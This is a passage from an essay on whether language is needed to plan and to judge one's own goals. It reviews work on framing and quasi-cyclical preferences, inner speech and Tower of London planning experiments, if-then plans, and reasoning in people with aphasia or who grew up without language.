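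Psychologists usually treat the influence of framing as a mistake. People rate the same minced beef differently depending on whether the label gives its fat content or its lean content. When choosing between two medical programmes, most people prefer the safe option if the descriptions give the number who will survive, but prefer to gamble if they give the number who will die. Both patterns violate *extensionality*, the principle that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the outcomes. People in these experiments typically fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent, and they tend to back away from their original answers when someone points it out.

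Some framing effects occur without words. In 2006 Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos let capuchins buy pieces of apple with tokens. One trader showed a monkey one piece and half the time added another. Another trader showed two pieces and half the time took one away. The monkeys got an average of one and a half pieces from either trader, but they preferred the one who sometimes added a piece. They evidently judged what they got against what they had first seen.

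Bermúdez argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that frames can also affect people who know exactly what is going on, and that this can be rational. His main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon's fleet cannot sail to Troy because the goddess Artemis has stilled the wind, and a prophet tells him that she demands the sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon thinks about killing her in two ways:

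- He prefers *Following Artemis's Will* to *Failing his Ships and People*.
- He prefers *Failing his Ships and People* to *Murdering his Daughter*.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences *quasi-cyclical* when an agent prefers an outcome framed one way, *F*₁(*o*), to an alternative *A*, but prefers *A* to the same outcome framed another way, *F*₂(*o*), while knowing that the outcome is the same.

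Agamemnon's preferences resemble cyclical preferences, which most decision theorists regard as irrational. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will always prefer another drink to the one she chooses. Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon is not in this position, because people's preferences are for outcomes framed in a certain way. Each frame makes one value vivid, such as loyalty to the fleet or love for a child, and evokes a different emotional response. When a situation involves several values and none of them includes the others, he thinks it can be reasonable to respond to all of them, even if the resulting preferences conflict.

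The employee might prefer *Running the Department* to staying where she is, but prefer staying where she is to *Let an Innocent Man Take the Blame*.

### Whether such preferences are rational

A natural objection is that she should combine the two descriptions. The outcome is then a promotion that depends on an innocent man taking the blame, and she has to decide once whether this is better or worse than staying where she is. Guala makes a similar point in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022). He thinks Bermúdez has confused preferences with the reasons, desires and emotions that precede them. In his view, a rational person forms a preference by identifying her reasons and then weighing them coherently.

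Bermúdez replies that this isn't always possible, because some reasons lose their force when one steps back from a particular frame. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, asks whether this is a claim about psychology or about what people ought to do. If the colleague's innocence stops troubling the employee whenever she thinks about the whole situation, this might show only that she is good at ignoring it. Bermúdez needs the stronger claim that she would be overlooking something she ought to consider.

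Dohrn also doubts that quasi-cyclical preferences exist. He holds that someone who deliberately and voluntarily chooses one option over another, after careful reflection and with all the relevant facts in view, does not prefer the other. Shakespeare's Macbeth kills King Duncan to take the throne, though he is Duncan's host and subject. Bermúdez says that, under another frame, Macbeth prefers doing his duty to murdering the king. Dohrn sees no reason to call this a preference rather than a wish. Macbeth's later remorse doesn't settle the matter, because his preferences may have changed or the wish may have persisted.

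He objects to the rationality of such preferences using the example of Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Another man faces punishment for offences that Valjean committed long ago. Valjean can confess, or he can stay hidden and go on supporting a town that depends on him, as well as a sick woman and her child. Valjean spends a night looking at the choice in different ways. He prefers to stay hidden when he thinks of it as serving the community, but prefers to confess when he thinks of it as taking responsibility for what he did.

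Dohrn grants that going through these frames is a rational way to reach a decision. But preferences also have to guide action, and he thinks quasi-cyclical preferences fail to do so. Whatever Valjean does, he knows that he prefers something else under some frame. Bermúdez himself condemns cyclical preferences because they leave a person with no option that she considers at least as good as every other. Dohrn thinks quasi-cyclical preferences have the same defect.

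Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, responds that this argument works only if one ignores the frames. Valjean confesses under the description "taking responsibility", and he prefers nothing to confessing under that description. He does prefer something to confessing under a different description, but Bermúdez counts that as a different object of choice.

This reply is consistent, but it seems too easy. Valjean knows that if he confesses, he both takes responsibility for his past and abandons the town. Treating these descriptions as different objects of choice explains how he can have both preferences, but he still has to decide which to act on.

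Bermúdez has a better case that such preferences exist. People often act against their preferences. Someone may stay at home although she prefers going to the gym, and describing her as weak-willed requires attributing to her a preference she did not act on. Observers attribute such preferences based on what people say as well as what they do. Macbeth says a great deal about his duty to Duncan, and Bermúdez thinks these speeches show more than an idle wish. However, the gym example does not show that such preferences are rational, since weakness of will is a standard case of irrationality.

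Bermúdez concedes that quasi-cyclical preferences are unstable, because what a person does depends on which frame is prominent at the time. Dohrn objects that this makes the action accidental. Bermúdez responds with an example of self-control. Someone who wants to save money may prefer spending it now to having more later, and yet prefer *Resisting Temptation* to spending it now, even though she knows that resisting temptation and having more later are the same option. If she thinks of resisting temptation because she has practised it as part of a considered plan for her life, then her acting on that thought is not accidental.

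That seems right, but most of the rationality then comes from her plan and practice. If she had trained herself to think of every purchase as *Living for Today*, her preferences would have the same structure and she would spend the money. Bermúdez accepts that we cannot tell whether an action is rational from the structure of the preferences alone, and that we also have to consider the person's wider motives and psychology. So the employee needs some way of judging which frame deserves her attention, and the frames themselves do not provide it.

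Dohrn gives a simpler account of self-control, in which reframing replaces one preference with another. Once the saver thinks of spending as giving in, she no longer prefers it. The same could happen to the employee when she realizes she would be letting an innocent man take the blame. Dohrn and Bermúdez agree that redescribing an option can be a sensible way to discover reasons for or against it. For the evaluation of goals, it matters more that the employee noticed an innocent man would be blamed than whether she ends up with one preference or two conflicting ones.

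When the employee redescribes an option, she notices a consideration that she had left out. A numeral cannot do this for a chimpanzee, but it helps the chimpanzee follow a rule it already knows by removing the sight of the sweets.

A frame may not have to be a sentence. Bermúdez attributes the effects of frames partly to the similarities people see between things and to their emotional responses, neither of which obviously requires words. But he also requires the agent to know that she is framing a single option in two ways, and much of his evidence about Macbeth comes from what Macbeth says. If a chimpanzee hesitates over food, an observer might reasonably conclude that it is torn. It would be much harder to show that the chimpanzee sees one outcome in two ways and knows that it is the same outcome.

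## Inner speech and planning

Before the employee speaks to her manager, she will probably tell herself silently to find the email that shows whose error it was, wait until he is alone, and not mention the promotion. Psychologists have tested whether this kind of inner speech helps people plan by stopping them from talking to themselves and checking whether they plan worse.

### From talking with others to talking to oneself

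Vygotsky thought that people learn to guide themselves with words because others first guide them that way. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) describe the steps in *Inner Speech*. A father doing a jigsaw with his daughter might say "corners first". Later she does a jigsaw alone and says "corners first" aloud, which psychologists call *private speech*. Eventually she says it only in her head.

Vygotsky thought that speech changes form as it becomes silent, whereas the behaviourist John B. Watson had supposed that it only gets quieter. People know what they are thinking about, so they can leave out most of the sentence. A single word can also take on private associations. "Interview", for example, might carry someone's worries and hopes about the next day. Fernyhough later proposed that inner speech is normally condensed like this and expands into something closer to conversation when a person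 is stressed or the task is hard. Vygotsky described the most condensed form as thinking in pure meanings, and it is hard to say how much of that is still language.

He wrote that once children can use speech to plan, the future becomes part of how they approach a situation, and words stand between an impulse and the act. Numerals did something similar for the chimpanzees in the experiment with sweets, without any grammar.

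This account is more modest than the developmental claim it may seem to imply. Some critics object that children can hold the sounds of words in mind, perhaps from 18 months, before they start talking to themselves, so private speech cannot be the origin of all verbal thinking. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept this but think it misses Vygotsky's point. They read him as explaining how children come to use language as a tool that improves and transforms abilities they are already developing. This does not imply that a child without language could never plan.

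### Blocking inner speech

In 2005 Fernyhough and Emma Fradley found the familiar link between private speech and success in five- and six-year-olds solving a planning puzzle. But the speech may have accompanied good planning without aiding it. To test whether it helps, experimenters have to prevent it. Articulatory suppression does this by having participants repeat a word during the main task, which leaves them little capacity to say anything else, aloud or silently.

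In 2009 Gregory Wallace and colleagues reported that adolescents needed more moves to solve a planning puzzle when they had to repeat a word while solving it. They compared this only with doing the puzzle on its own, so the cause could have been the loss of inner speech or just the distraction of doing two things at once, which is hard even when neither involves words.

Repeating a word blocks inner speech, but it also requires movement and some attention. Experimenters therefore usually compare it with a second task that has the same demands but no words, such as tapping a foot at the same pace. If repeating a word impairs performance more than tapping does, the difference should come from blocking speech. This comparison is fair only if the two are about equally demanding. Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake tested this in 2003 with a picture-matching task that they assumed needed no words,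 and found that repeating a word and tapping affected adults equally. Experimenters cannot assume the same result with a different task or with children.

### The Tower of London

The most common planning test of this kind is the *Tower of London*, which the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced in 1982. It has three coloured disks and three pegs. The tall peg holds three disks, the middle peg two and the short peg one. The player has to turn one arrangement into another in as few moves as possible, moving one disk at a time.

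Suppose the tall peg holds a green disk on top of a red one, the middle peg holds a blue disk, and the short peg is empty. The player has to end up with green alone on the tall peg and red on top of blue on the middle peg. Green is already on the right peg, but it is in the way. The shortest solution has three moves:

1. Move green to the short peg.
2. Move red onto blue.
3. Move green back to the tall peg.

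A player who starts by putting green on top of blue fills the middle peg, so red cannot go there yet and she will need four moves in all. To avoid this, she has to think about where red is going before she moves green.

Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010), in *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning*, gave such puzzles to 30 children aged seven to ten. Each child solved one set while saying "Monday" once a second and another while tapping a foot at the same rate. The experimenters told the children how many moves each puzzle needed, asked them to plan ahead, and gave them a sticker for each puzzle they solved in that many moves. The children did about as well while saying "Monday" as while tapping.

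The reason may be that the children did little planning in the tapping condition, although the experimenters had asked them to plan. Video recordings showed that they made their first move after about three seconds and took no longer over hard puzzles than easy ones.

The researchers therefore changed the procedure for another 30 children. Each child had to imagine the moves, say how many there were, and only then carry them out. The child said "Monday" or tapped only while working out the answer. The children solved about two thirds of the puzzles while tapping and significantly fewer while saying "Monday". So the effect appeared when children had to plan, but not when an adult merely told them to.

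The children in the second experiment also talked to themselves much more, doing so on nearly half the puzzles in the tapping condition, compared with 7 percent in the first experiment. On puzzles that needed four moves, the children who talked most while tapping tended to show the largest drop in performance when they had to say "Monday" (correlation 0.47). This is consistent with the idea that saying the word hurt performance by blocking useful self-talk.

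The correlation was not significant for puzzles of two, three or five moves. Lidstone and colleagues had predicted a correlation only at intermediate difficulty, because children solve easy puzzles with silent speech and talking does not help with puzzles that are too hard for them. But three moves could also count as intermediate, and they had not predicted that suppression would do as much harm on the hardest puzzles as on the others. With so few children, the correlation is suggestive at best.

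Another worry is that the new procedure tested memory, since the children had to remember a whole sequence of moves. Lidstone and colleagues reply that planning always requires memory, because people have to keep an unfinished plan in mind while revising it. The worry hardly matters for the weak claim. If words help the employee only by keeping her plan available while she checks it, they still help her to plan, much as Clark thinks a written list would.

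Saying "Monday" may have been harder than tapping. The children made mistakes in saying it on about 20 percent of the puzzles, and in tapping on 9 percent. Some of the loss could therefore have come from the difficulty of saying "Monday" rather than from the lack of inner speech.

### Why the results conflict

*Verbal mediation of cognition in children with Specific Language Impairment* (2012), by the same researchers, found a similar loss. It compared 21 children whose language was unusually poor with 21 others on puzzles done while repeating a word, while tapping, or with no second task. Both groups did worse when repeating a word than when tapping, so children with poor language may also rely on talking to themselves.

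Gangopadhyay, McDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Planning Abilities in Bilingual and Monolingual Children*, found that children planned worse while saying a word aloud, which interferes with inner speech, but not significantly worse than while tapping. They gave four-move puzzles on a computer to 88 children aged nine to twelve, half of whom spoke both English and Spanish. The children needed an average of 4.65 moves with no second task, 5.23 while tapping, and 5.31 while saying "maybe". They made their first move sooner while saying "maybe".

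| | Lidstone and colleagues, second experiment | Gangopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Wooden; the child had to state the number of moves first | On a screen; the experimenters asked the child to think first |
| Repeated word | "Monday", once a second | "maybe", every three quarters of a second |
| Second task with more mistakes | Repeating the word | Tapping |
| Did repeating the word do more harm than tapping? | Yes | No |

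Gangopadhyay's group found that the children managed 92 percent of the "maybes" but only 65 percent of the taps, the reverse of the imbalance in the earlier study. Unequal second tasks could therefore have pushed the result of each study in the observed direction. If tapping was unusually hard for the children at the computer, it could have concealed a real effect of blocking speech.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues suggest instead that a flat puzzle on a screen is easier to solve by picturing the moves, and that words may even interfere. A 1999 experiment by Louise Phillips and colleagues fits this suggestion. Young adults solved a harder, five-disk version of the puzzle just as accurately while repeating words, and they spent less time planning.

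The children at the computer may also not have planned much. They made their first move after four or five seconds, and the task did not require a complete plan by then. In this respect they resemble the children in Lidstone's first experiment, who also showed no effect. Deciding between these explanations would take an experiment that requires children to state their plans in both the wooden and the computer version, with second tasks of equal difficulty.

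Differences in procedure like these are common. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 studies from the previous ten years. Participants repeated, for example, "la", "December" or the number 753. Some said it aloud, while others whispered it, mouthed it or only thought it, which the experimenter could not check. Some followed a metronome, which adds a sound to attend to, and others chose their own pace. The studies also differed in whether participants first saw or heard what they had to repeat, and in how much they had to remember.

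Any of these choices might matter. A word such as "Monday" may remind people of things that "la" does not, and three digits use more memory than one. De Livio and colleagues found that researchers seldom justify their choice by predicting how it will affect the main task, and that no study has tested whether long and short words interfere to different degrees. So when suppression has an effect in one study and none in another, the difference could be due to the main task, the repeated word or the comparison task. A single study with a well-matched control can still be informative, but adding up successes and failures across studies is risky.

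### Reminding oneself what to do

The evidence is more consistent for a simpler skill, remembering what one is supposed to be doing. In 2001 Alan Baddeley, Dino Chincotta and Anna Adlam had people work through lists of arithmetic problems. Some lists used the same operation throughout, and others alternated between addition and subtraction. Reciting a familiar sequence such as the months slowed people mainly on the alternating lists. Speech evidently mattered less for the arithmetic than for keeping track of whether to add or subtract.

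Emerson and Miyake added the control, comparing foot-tapping with repeating "a-b-c". Repeating the letters slowed switching between addition and subtraction much more than tapping did, but the effect was smaller when a plus or minus sign appeared next to each problem. The task required a reminder of which operation came next. Saying "add, subtract, add" to oneself was one way to provide it, and printed signs could replace much of that inner speech.

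Inner speech also seems to help people hold back a response. In a 2010 experiment by Alexa Tullett and Michael Inzlicht, people had to press a key for some signals and refrain for others. They wrongly pressed the key more often while repeating the word "computer" than while drawing circles with their weaker hand.

In *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012) found something similar with a newly acquired habit. Students pressed keys to follow a dot that, unknown to them, moved in a repeating pattern. They then had to produce a sequence as unlike the pattern as possible. Those who repeated "ba" while doing this reproduced more of the old pattern than those who tapped or had no second task. They could still recognise fragments of the pattern, so they had not forgotten it. Like the three-year-olds who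 pointed at the larger pile of sweets, they could not use what they knew to control what they did.

In 2023 Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 studies that had blocked inner speech and included some kind of control. They left out studies that focused on children or patients, so their conclusions are mainly about healthy adults. They found good evidence that inner speech helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names. It also seems to help people remind or restrain themselves, as in task switching, and keep track of intermediate results, as in mental arithmetic.

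The evidence was weaker for tasks that depend on visual details that are hard to name, for combining information from different senses, and for working out what other people think. The last of these is relevant to the employee, who has to predict how her manager will react. These results support the weak claim for some tasks but give little reason to believe that inner speech improves thinking in general.

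### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse on a test of memory for words and had more trouble judging whether words rhyme, but the two groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks. This suggests that task switching does not depend on inner speech.

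This finding is compatible with the evidence that blocking inner speech makes switching harder. Suppression takes away a method that people normally use and gives them no time to develop another, whereas people who have never relied on an inner voice may have found a different way to remind themselves. Similarly, a sighted person in a blindfold walks into furniture, while someone who has been blind for years may cross the same room easily. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, Nedergaard and Lupyan suspect that such strategies often hide the effects of having little inner speech.

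So even a large, well-controlled effect of suppression would show only that certain people were using words for a task. This would not establish the strong claim, because the task might not require words.

Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word *anendophasia* for having no experience of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that people who reported little inner speech performed differently from those who reported more, but denies that this shows anyone lacks it entirely. People who report little may still have some, and those whose inner speech is highly condensed might not recognise it as speech when filling in a questionnaire.

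Both sides appealed to results from Hurlburt's bleep method. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt responded that anendophasia is a kind of experience rather than a theoretical construct, and that describing an experience faithfully is different from validating a measure. This seems right, because a questionnaire score can predict how well people judge rhymes without showing what their experience is like.

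The dispute matters less to planning than one might expect. Adults who report little inner speech still learned a language, can talk to other people, and can write things down. Even if some of them never talk to themselves silently, they have language, so their cases cannot refute the strong or developmental claim. People who have lost language through brain damage provide a more demanding test.

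### Plans with an "if" in them

Researchers can also give people particular words, rather than take words away as in the experiments so far, and see whether they act differently. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal, such as "I want to exercise more", from a plan, such as "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool", which he called an *implementation intention*.

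In a 1997 experiment, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report about how they spent Christmas Eve and to send it in soon afterwards. Some also had to decide exactly when and where they would write it. About three quarters of those students wrote it on time, compared with a third of the others.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in a 2006 meta-analysis. On average, people who made them did 0.65 of a standard deviation better. If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with a plan ahead of roughly 74 percent of people without one. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests. The average effects ranged from about 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed it, and when people were strongly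 motivated to reach the goal.

The wording of if-then plans may not explain their better results. Such a plan also makes a person choose an occasion and an action, and connect the two. Studies that use the if-then form may also differ from other studies in what goals people have, or in how carefully the experimenters explain the plan. A stricter test would keep the occasion and the action the same and change only the wording. An even more informative test would have some people picture themselves leaving work and walking to the pool without saying anything to themselves, although many would probably put it into words anyway.

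According to Gollwitzer's own explanation, the sentence matters less once a person has formed the plan. Having chosen an occasion, she notices it more easily, and it then prompts the action without further deliberation. If he is right, the swimmer needs no inner speech on Monday evening, because the sentence has already linked the occasion to the action. An animal can acquire a similar link by training, but the sentence lets the swimmer create one at once, for an occasion that has not yet happened.

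### Goals that someone has already set

People don't judge a goal in any of these experiments. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe planning as evaluating and choosing a sequence of actions that will lead to the desired goal. In the Tower of London task, the experimenter sets that goal and rewards the child for reaching it. A child who stopped because she saw no reason for the towers to match would have evaluated the goal, perhaps sensibly, but she would have failed the test.

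The other tasks also didn't require participants to evaluate their goals. Baddeley's participants had to remember whether to add or subtract, but didn't have to decide whether the sums were worth doing. Refraining from pressing a key takes self-control, but the experimenter had already decided which presses were mistakes.

Implementation intentions come closer to ordinary life, because people often use them for goals they chose themselves. But people choose the goal before making the plan, and the plan can serve a bad goal as well as a good one. The employee could tell herself, "If he mentions the lost client, I will change the subject". If the technique works as well for her as for the swimmer, it will make her more likely to let her colleague take the blame.

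Planning can still give her something to evaluate. She may not notice how the promotion would harm her colleague until she goes through the steps and finds that one of them is to say nothing when her manager accuses him. Inner speech may help her notice this if it helps her keep track of the steps. To learn whether she also needs inner speech to judge the goal, experimenters would have to let people choose between goals of their own and test whether blocking inner speech changed their judgments of those goals, rather than how efficiently they pursued them.

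## Planning and reasoning when language is lost or was never learned

A stroke can destroy most of a person's language while sparing much of the rest of the brain, so its effects can help show whether people need words to plan and reason. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that people can lose language this way and still plan and reason. They conclude that people use language mainly to share their thoughts, and that every kind of thinking tested so far is possible without it.

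Their main evidence is a *double dissociation*. Some people with severe aphasia reason well, and some people with good language reason badly. People with Williams syndrome, for example, have intellectual disabilities but can understand words and build sentences, and some brain injuries impair problem-solving but not language.

Finding only people who lost language but kept their reasoning, or only people with the opposite pattern, could mislead. If only the first pattern occurred, the reasoning tests might be easier than the language tests, so that even a damaged brain could pass them. The opposite pattern, in which people speak fluently but reason badly, makes this unlikely. But it doesn't count against the strong claim, which is about what an agent without language cannot do.

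Fedorenko and her co-authors also argue from the form of languages. Common words tend to be short, and speakers tend to put related words close together, which makes sentences easier to say and to follow. Many words are ambiguous. Listeners can work out the meaning from context, but ambiguity would be odd in a code for private thought, since thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person who has them. These are good reasons to believe that communication shaped languages, but people could still think in a language shaped by communication.

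### Finding the language areas

Brain imaging makes it possible to study healthy people. The procedure has two steps:

1. *Locating the areas.* A volunteer in a scanner reads or hears sentences, and then something similar without meaning, such as strings of invented words. The areas that are more active during the sentences are that person's language areas.
2. *Testing them.* The same volunteer does a task that involves thinking but no sentences, such as arithmetic. The researchers measure how active the language areas are.

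Researchers locate the language areas separately in each volunteer because these areas lie close to others with different functions. Averaging many brains could blur two neighbouring areas into one, so that language and arithmetic would seem to share it.

The language areas are mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They respond to spoken, written and signed language, most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to invented words, so they seem to handle both grammar and word meanings. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, they show little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result. In that experiment, part of a network for understanding other minds responded when communicating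 took more effort but not when the language was harder, while language areas showed the opposite pattern.

Inactivity in these areas is evidence of thinking without language only if the areas contain all of a person's language, which some neuroscientists doubt. Fedorenko has published replies to several critiques, including "Language is widely distributed throughout the brain", and her laboratory, EvLab, lists those replies.

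Brain activity can also be misleading, because a scan can show which areas people use for a task but not whether they need them. Testing that requires studying people with damage to those areas. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova et al., 2021) reports that healthy people's language areas became active when they judged pictures of events, though less than when they read about the same events. Yet two people with extensive damage to these areas, S.A. and P.R., did as well as healthy people on a task of this kind. Neither could name a single picture aloud, and when they had to write the names instead, S.A. got 24 out of 60 and P.R. got two.

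### Reasoning with little grammar

Some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what other people believe. Fedorenko and colleagues also include planning, but the study they cite for it concerned *paroxysmal aphasia*, in which language fails in temporary attacks.

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a patient who had lost most grammar could still reason about causes and about other minds. Researchers often test reasoning about other minds with *false belief* tasks. For example, someone puts a coin in a box and leaves the room, and another person moves the coin to a drawer. A participant who understands other minds will expect the first person to look in the box. The patient passed a test of this ability after some training in what to do.

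Apperly and colleagues studied another patient, PH, in more detail in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning* (2006). PH had trouble with sentences that contain a clause within a clause, such as "She thinks that the coin is in the box", which some psychologists believe children need in order to understand false beliefs. PH was nevertheless almost perfect on the false belief tasks, and also succeeded on a wordless task about one person's belief about another person's belief. The employee needs this ability to see that her manager is wrong about her colleague.

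Not all forms of aphasia spare the ability to understand other minds. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, report that people with one degenerative form have difficulty with this, though the disease may also damage more than language.

Arithmetic is an interesting test because it has something like a grammar of its own. Swapping the numbers in "9 − 4" changes its meaning, just as swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" does. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested patients who had severe trouble with grammar. The patients did as well as healthy people on a variety of numerical tasks. They still had numerals, which Fedorenko and colleagues count as symbols but not as language.

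### Patients who understand few words

Juliana Baldo and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2005, after giving 41 stroke patients the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The cards show one to four shapes in various colours. The patient has to work out whether to sort them by colour, shape or number, and the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect". After a while the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the patient has to find the new one.

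Patients with poorer language did worse, and comprehension mattered most. Their language scores were unrelated to how well they copied patterns with blocks, so the result does not look like a general decline. In a later study, *Is relational reasoning dependent on language?* (2010), Baldo, Bunge and colleagues had 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes complete visual patterns. People with aphasia had particular trouble when they had to work out how the parts of a pattern were related, and less when they could match it by eye.

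In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) repeated the card-sorting study with 81 patients and compared the scores of 60 patients on three other tests. All the patients had had left-hemisphere strokes, but some had normal language.

| Test | Patients with aphasia | Patients without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
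| Sorting cards by changing rules | 2.6 of 6 sorts completed | 4.4 of 6 sorts completed |
| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 35% | 61% |
| Pointing to what is missing from a drawing | 49% | 69% |
| Finding the same face among six | 81% | 84% |

The difference was statistically significant on the story test but not on the missing-part test. Baldo and colleagues infer that aphasia goes with a problem in reasoning rather than in seeing or paying attention. The results don't clearly support this inference. The gaps were 26 and about 20 points, and the fact that only the first was significant does not establish that it is really larger. By the norms for their age, more of the patients with aphasia were badly impaired on the missing-part test (19 percent) than on the story test (14 percent).

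The patients with aphasia also had much more brain damage, about four times the volume among those who took the picture tests. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments are less reliable when groups differ so much. Fedorenko and colleagues expect some patients to lose both language and reasoning, because the brain areas for the two are adjacent and a large stroke can damage both.

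Baldo and colleagues reply that the patients who reasoned well in other studies had not lost the part of language that matters for reasoning. People whose main problem is grammar can usually match words to pictures, as S.A. and P.R. could. They may also still have inner speech. In one study of patients who mainly had trouble producing words, 82 percent said they could hear the word in their heads but could not say it. Baldo's own patients with poor grammar did fairly well at sorting cards. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia, who understand little and produce little meaningful speech, did far worse, and neither they nor the patients with a similar condition completed more than one sort.

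The false belief tasks have a related difficulty. Patients have to understand the task, and Baldo and colleagues say they could not explain such a task to their most impaired patients, so anyone who passes probably has some language left. PH's success therefore counts against the idea that thinking about beliefs requires intact grammar, but it does not show that PH could have managed without any words. It also does not show that PH could reason well in general, because PH did very badly on card sorting.

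One of Baldo's patients had Wernicke's aphasia but scored 70 percent on the story test. That is above the average for patients without aphasia, although Baldo and colleagues class it as moderately impaired. The result counts against Baldo's position, because such a patient should have failed the test if people needed language for it.

Baldo and colleagues think that language supports reasoning, probably through inner speech, and that people in some cultures may rely on this more than others, but they do not claim that people need language to reason. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words can improve performance on some tasks. Both positions are compatible with the weak claim, but neither supports the strong one.

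### Growing up without language

Adults with aphasia can succeed without much language, which counts against the strong claim for the abilities tested. It doesn't count against the developmental claim, because these people had already learned a language. The case of a woman known as Chelsea tests the developmental claim more directly. She was born deaf, and nobody treated her hearing loss or taught her a language until she was 32. Before then, she communicated with her family by pointing, gesturing and miming, did household chores and looked after younger siblings. After she received hearing aids and lessons in spoken and signed English, she learned many words but very little grammar.

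Between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea repeatedly took the tests that Baldo and colleagues had used with stroke patients. She was average or better at finding what was missing from a drawing, copying patterns with blocks and doing jigsaws. She always scored in the impaired range on the story test, although she solved the first item and so evidently understood the task. On the visual pattern test, she solved all the items that could be matched by eye, but only 20 percent of those that required her to work out relations.

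Like the stroke patients with poor grammar, Chelsea knew words but could not combine them. The patients did fairly well on the story test, and she did not. Because they had learned language in childhood, this contrast gives some support to the developmental claim. But Chelsea had also missed school. Baldo and colleagues think a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores, and they note that her parents did well with only six and nine years of school. Even so, having some schooling is different from having none, and someone who has never seen a comic strip may find it especially hard to put one in order.

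She also could not hear, and deafness might affect thinking in ways unrelated to language. Researchers can separate the effects of deafness from those of missing language by comparing two groups of deaf children. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who often cannot sign, so they may get little language in their early years. Those with deaf parents can learn to sign from birth.

In 2017 Matthew Hall and colleagues asked parents about their children's *executive function*, which includes planning, controlling impulses and keeping track of a task. Deaf children who had signed from birth had no more problems than hearing children, so deafness alone does not seem to harm this ability, though parents' reports are a rough measure. In the same year Nicola Botting and colleagues found that deaf children did worse than hearing children on non-verbal tests of executive function. Their statistical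 analysis suggested that differences in language affected executive function rather than the other way round. That fits the developmental claim, but the analysis cannot rule out something else that affects both language and executive function, such as how much time adults spend playing with a child.

Reasoning doesn't seem to depend on language alone. In *Mind over grammar*, Siegal and colleagues (2001) conclude from studies of deaf children that knowing grammar is not enough to make someone reason well about other minds. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. So the developmental claim is probably false of reasoning in general, but it could still be true of a particular ability, such as judging one's own goals.

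Fedorenko and colleagues also cite evidence that the areas for language and reasoning are already separate in young children. This has less bearing on the developmental claim than they suggest, because words might teach a child to make a comparison that she then makes with other parts of her brain. In some experiments, young children solved puzzles about relative size after an adult called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". There is also little brain imaging evidence on how these areas change between six months and three years, the most relevant age, when children begin to link words to meanings.

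### Whether the patients still had a language inside

In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull (2024) thinks that none of this evidence separates thought from language. He complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define either term. That is unfair, because they describe language as what lets people produce and interpret meaningful sequences of words, and thought as knowledge of the world and reasoning with that knowledge.

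His more serious objection is that the tests measure *performance*, what people can do with their language, rather than *competence*, their underlying knowledge of it. He points out that some people speak normally but cannot read, and that this doesn't show that humans evolved a separate faculty for reading. Similarly, a patient who cannot speak or follow a sentence might still have the underlying system and think with it.

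This is possible, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Watumull says that no experiment could refute people's introspective sense that they create a thought as they put it into words. By "language" he also means a general system that can combine musical notes or numbers as well as words, which is much closer to a language of thought than to English. If S.A. reasons in such a code, the case still counts against the strong claim, because that claim concerns public language.

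Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, treats patients with global aphasia as evidence that a language of thought exists. If they reason without English, they presumably reason in some other medium. But their test scores don't show that this medium has sentences. The patients might use images for one task and something like a map for another.

By "thought", Watumull means proposing ideas and criticising them, and he has a point when it comes to evaluating goals. Card sorting involves some of this, since the patient has to give up a rule that no longer works, but the examiner supplies the criticism by saying "incorrect". The employee gets no such feedback when she asks herself whether the promotion is worth having.

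The other tasks have the same limitation as the planning puzzles: somebody else sets the goal. Fedorenko and colleagues do not list moral judgement or the evaluation of one's own goals among the kinds of thinking tested in aphasia or in the scanner, so their claim that all tested forms of thought survive without language does not cover the ability at issue here. Chelsea's history does not help either. Looking after younger children would have given her many occasions to put their needs before her own wishes, but her family did not report whether she ever judged one of those wishes to be wrong.

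### When language joins in
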